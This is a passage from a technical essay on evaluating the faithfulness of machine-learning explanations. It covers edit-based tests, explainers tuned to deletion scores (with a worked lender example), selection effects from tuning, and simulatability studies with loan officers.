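The method still assumes that the edits work as intended. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models by putting the new fact in the prompt, and they used prepared explanations that matched the edits. A model might answer no without using the new fact, and the explanation labelled faithful would then be unfaithful. They therefore examined how reliable the edits were. Still, an edit is better evidence than an explainer's reputation, because the evaluator knows what changed and can check whether it had the intended effect.

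This newer work gives no more reason to trust faithfulness metrics than there was in 2019, but it tests different ones. Those metrics score written explanations, so their near-random results don't carry over to attribution metrics such as comprehensiveness or infidelity. An evaluator could adapt the design to attributions by training two models that give the same output for an input but rely on different features, then checking whether each metric scores the right explanation higher for each model. Shanklin and colleagues point out that any such test is limited, because a metric can reliably measure something that is wrong for the purpose.

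### Explainers tuned to the metric

Even a metric that passes these tests can become unreliable once people optimise for it. Shanklin and colleagues mention DeepFaith, a framework that combines ten faithfulness metrics to train an explainer. Developers can also optimise for a metric less directly, by choosing an explainer's settings according to its deletion score and then reporting that score.

Suppose a lender's model is f(x) = x₂(0.6 + 0.3x₁), where x₁ is 1 for the half of applicants with a high income and 0 for the rest, and x₂ is a country code that is 1 for everybody. The output for a high-income applicant is 0.9. An explainer trained to minimise the deletion score, with deleted features set to zero, would rank the country code first.

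| Ranking | Deletion score, replacing with zeros | Deletion score, replacing with averages |
|---|---|---|
| Country code first | 0 | 0.825 |
| Income first | 0.3 | 0.75 |

Lower is better, so the two replacement values favour opposite rankings. Setting the country code to zero creates an applicant who doesn't exist in the data, and the tuned explainer exploits that. Its explanation correctly describes what the formula does at zero, but the country code can't explain why one real applicant scores higher than another.

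Tuning can also improve a score by chance. Suppose 100 versions of an explainer are equally faithful, and their measured scores differ only by sampling error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best score will typically be about 0.125 better than the average. Scoring the chosen version again on new inputs with new random seeds removes this advantage.

New inputs don't help with the country code, because every applicant has the same one. The evaluator needs a metric that the developer didn't use for tuning, preferably one that removes features differently. Training an explainer on ten metrics leaves few independent metrics to evaluate it with, especially if all ten rely on similar altered inputs. A study should report which metrics influenced the design or settings of each explainer.

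### Do higher scores help people?

A valid measure of faithfulness can still fail to predict whether an explanation helps anyone. The meta-evaluations above tested metrics using noise, random scores, decision trees and edited models, but did not check whether people do better at a task with higher-scoring explanations.

*Simulatability*, one of the seven metrics that Zaman and Srivastava tested, comes closest to such a task. It is a simulator's accuracy in predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation, minus its accuracy from the input alone. The simulator can be a person or another model. If loan officers correctly predict 60% of a model's decisions from the applications alone and 75% when they also see explanations, the simulatability is 0.15.

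An unfaithful explanation can still score high if it helps people predict the model's output. For example, "this application has serious problems" hints at a refusal, so it can help officers predict the decision without telling them what caused it. A faithful explanation can also fail to help. In the sensor example, the scores (3, −2) describe the model correctly, but a reader who doesn't know that the second sensor cancels noise may predict the wrong output for a new pair of readings.

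An evaluator can reduce the first problem by asking people to predict the model's output after a change to the input. For example, officers could see an explanation of a refusal and then say whether the model would approve the same applicant with a higher income. A hint about the original decision helps much less with that question.

The evaluator can then compare each explainer's faithfulness score with the improvement in people's predictions. Six explainers are too few for a convincing result, because a rank correlation would have to reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Testing the explainers on several models gives more comparisons, although not fully independent ones. The evaluator can also choose two explanations of the same prediction, one with a much higher faithfulness score than the other, and show each person one of them at random. This directly tests whether the difference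 in scores matters to the people who use the explanations.
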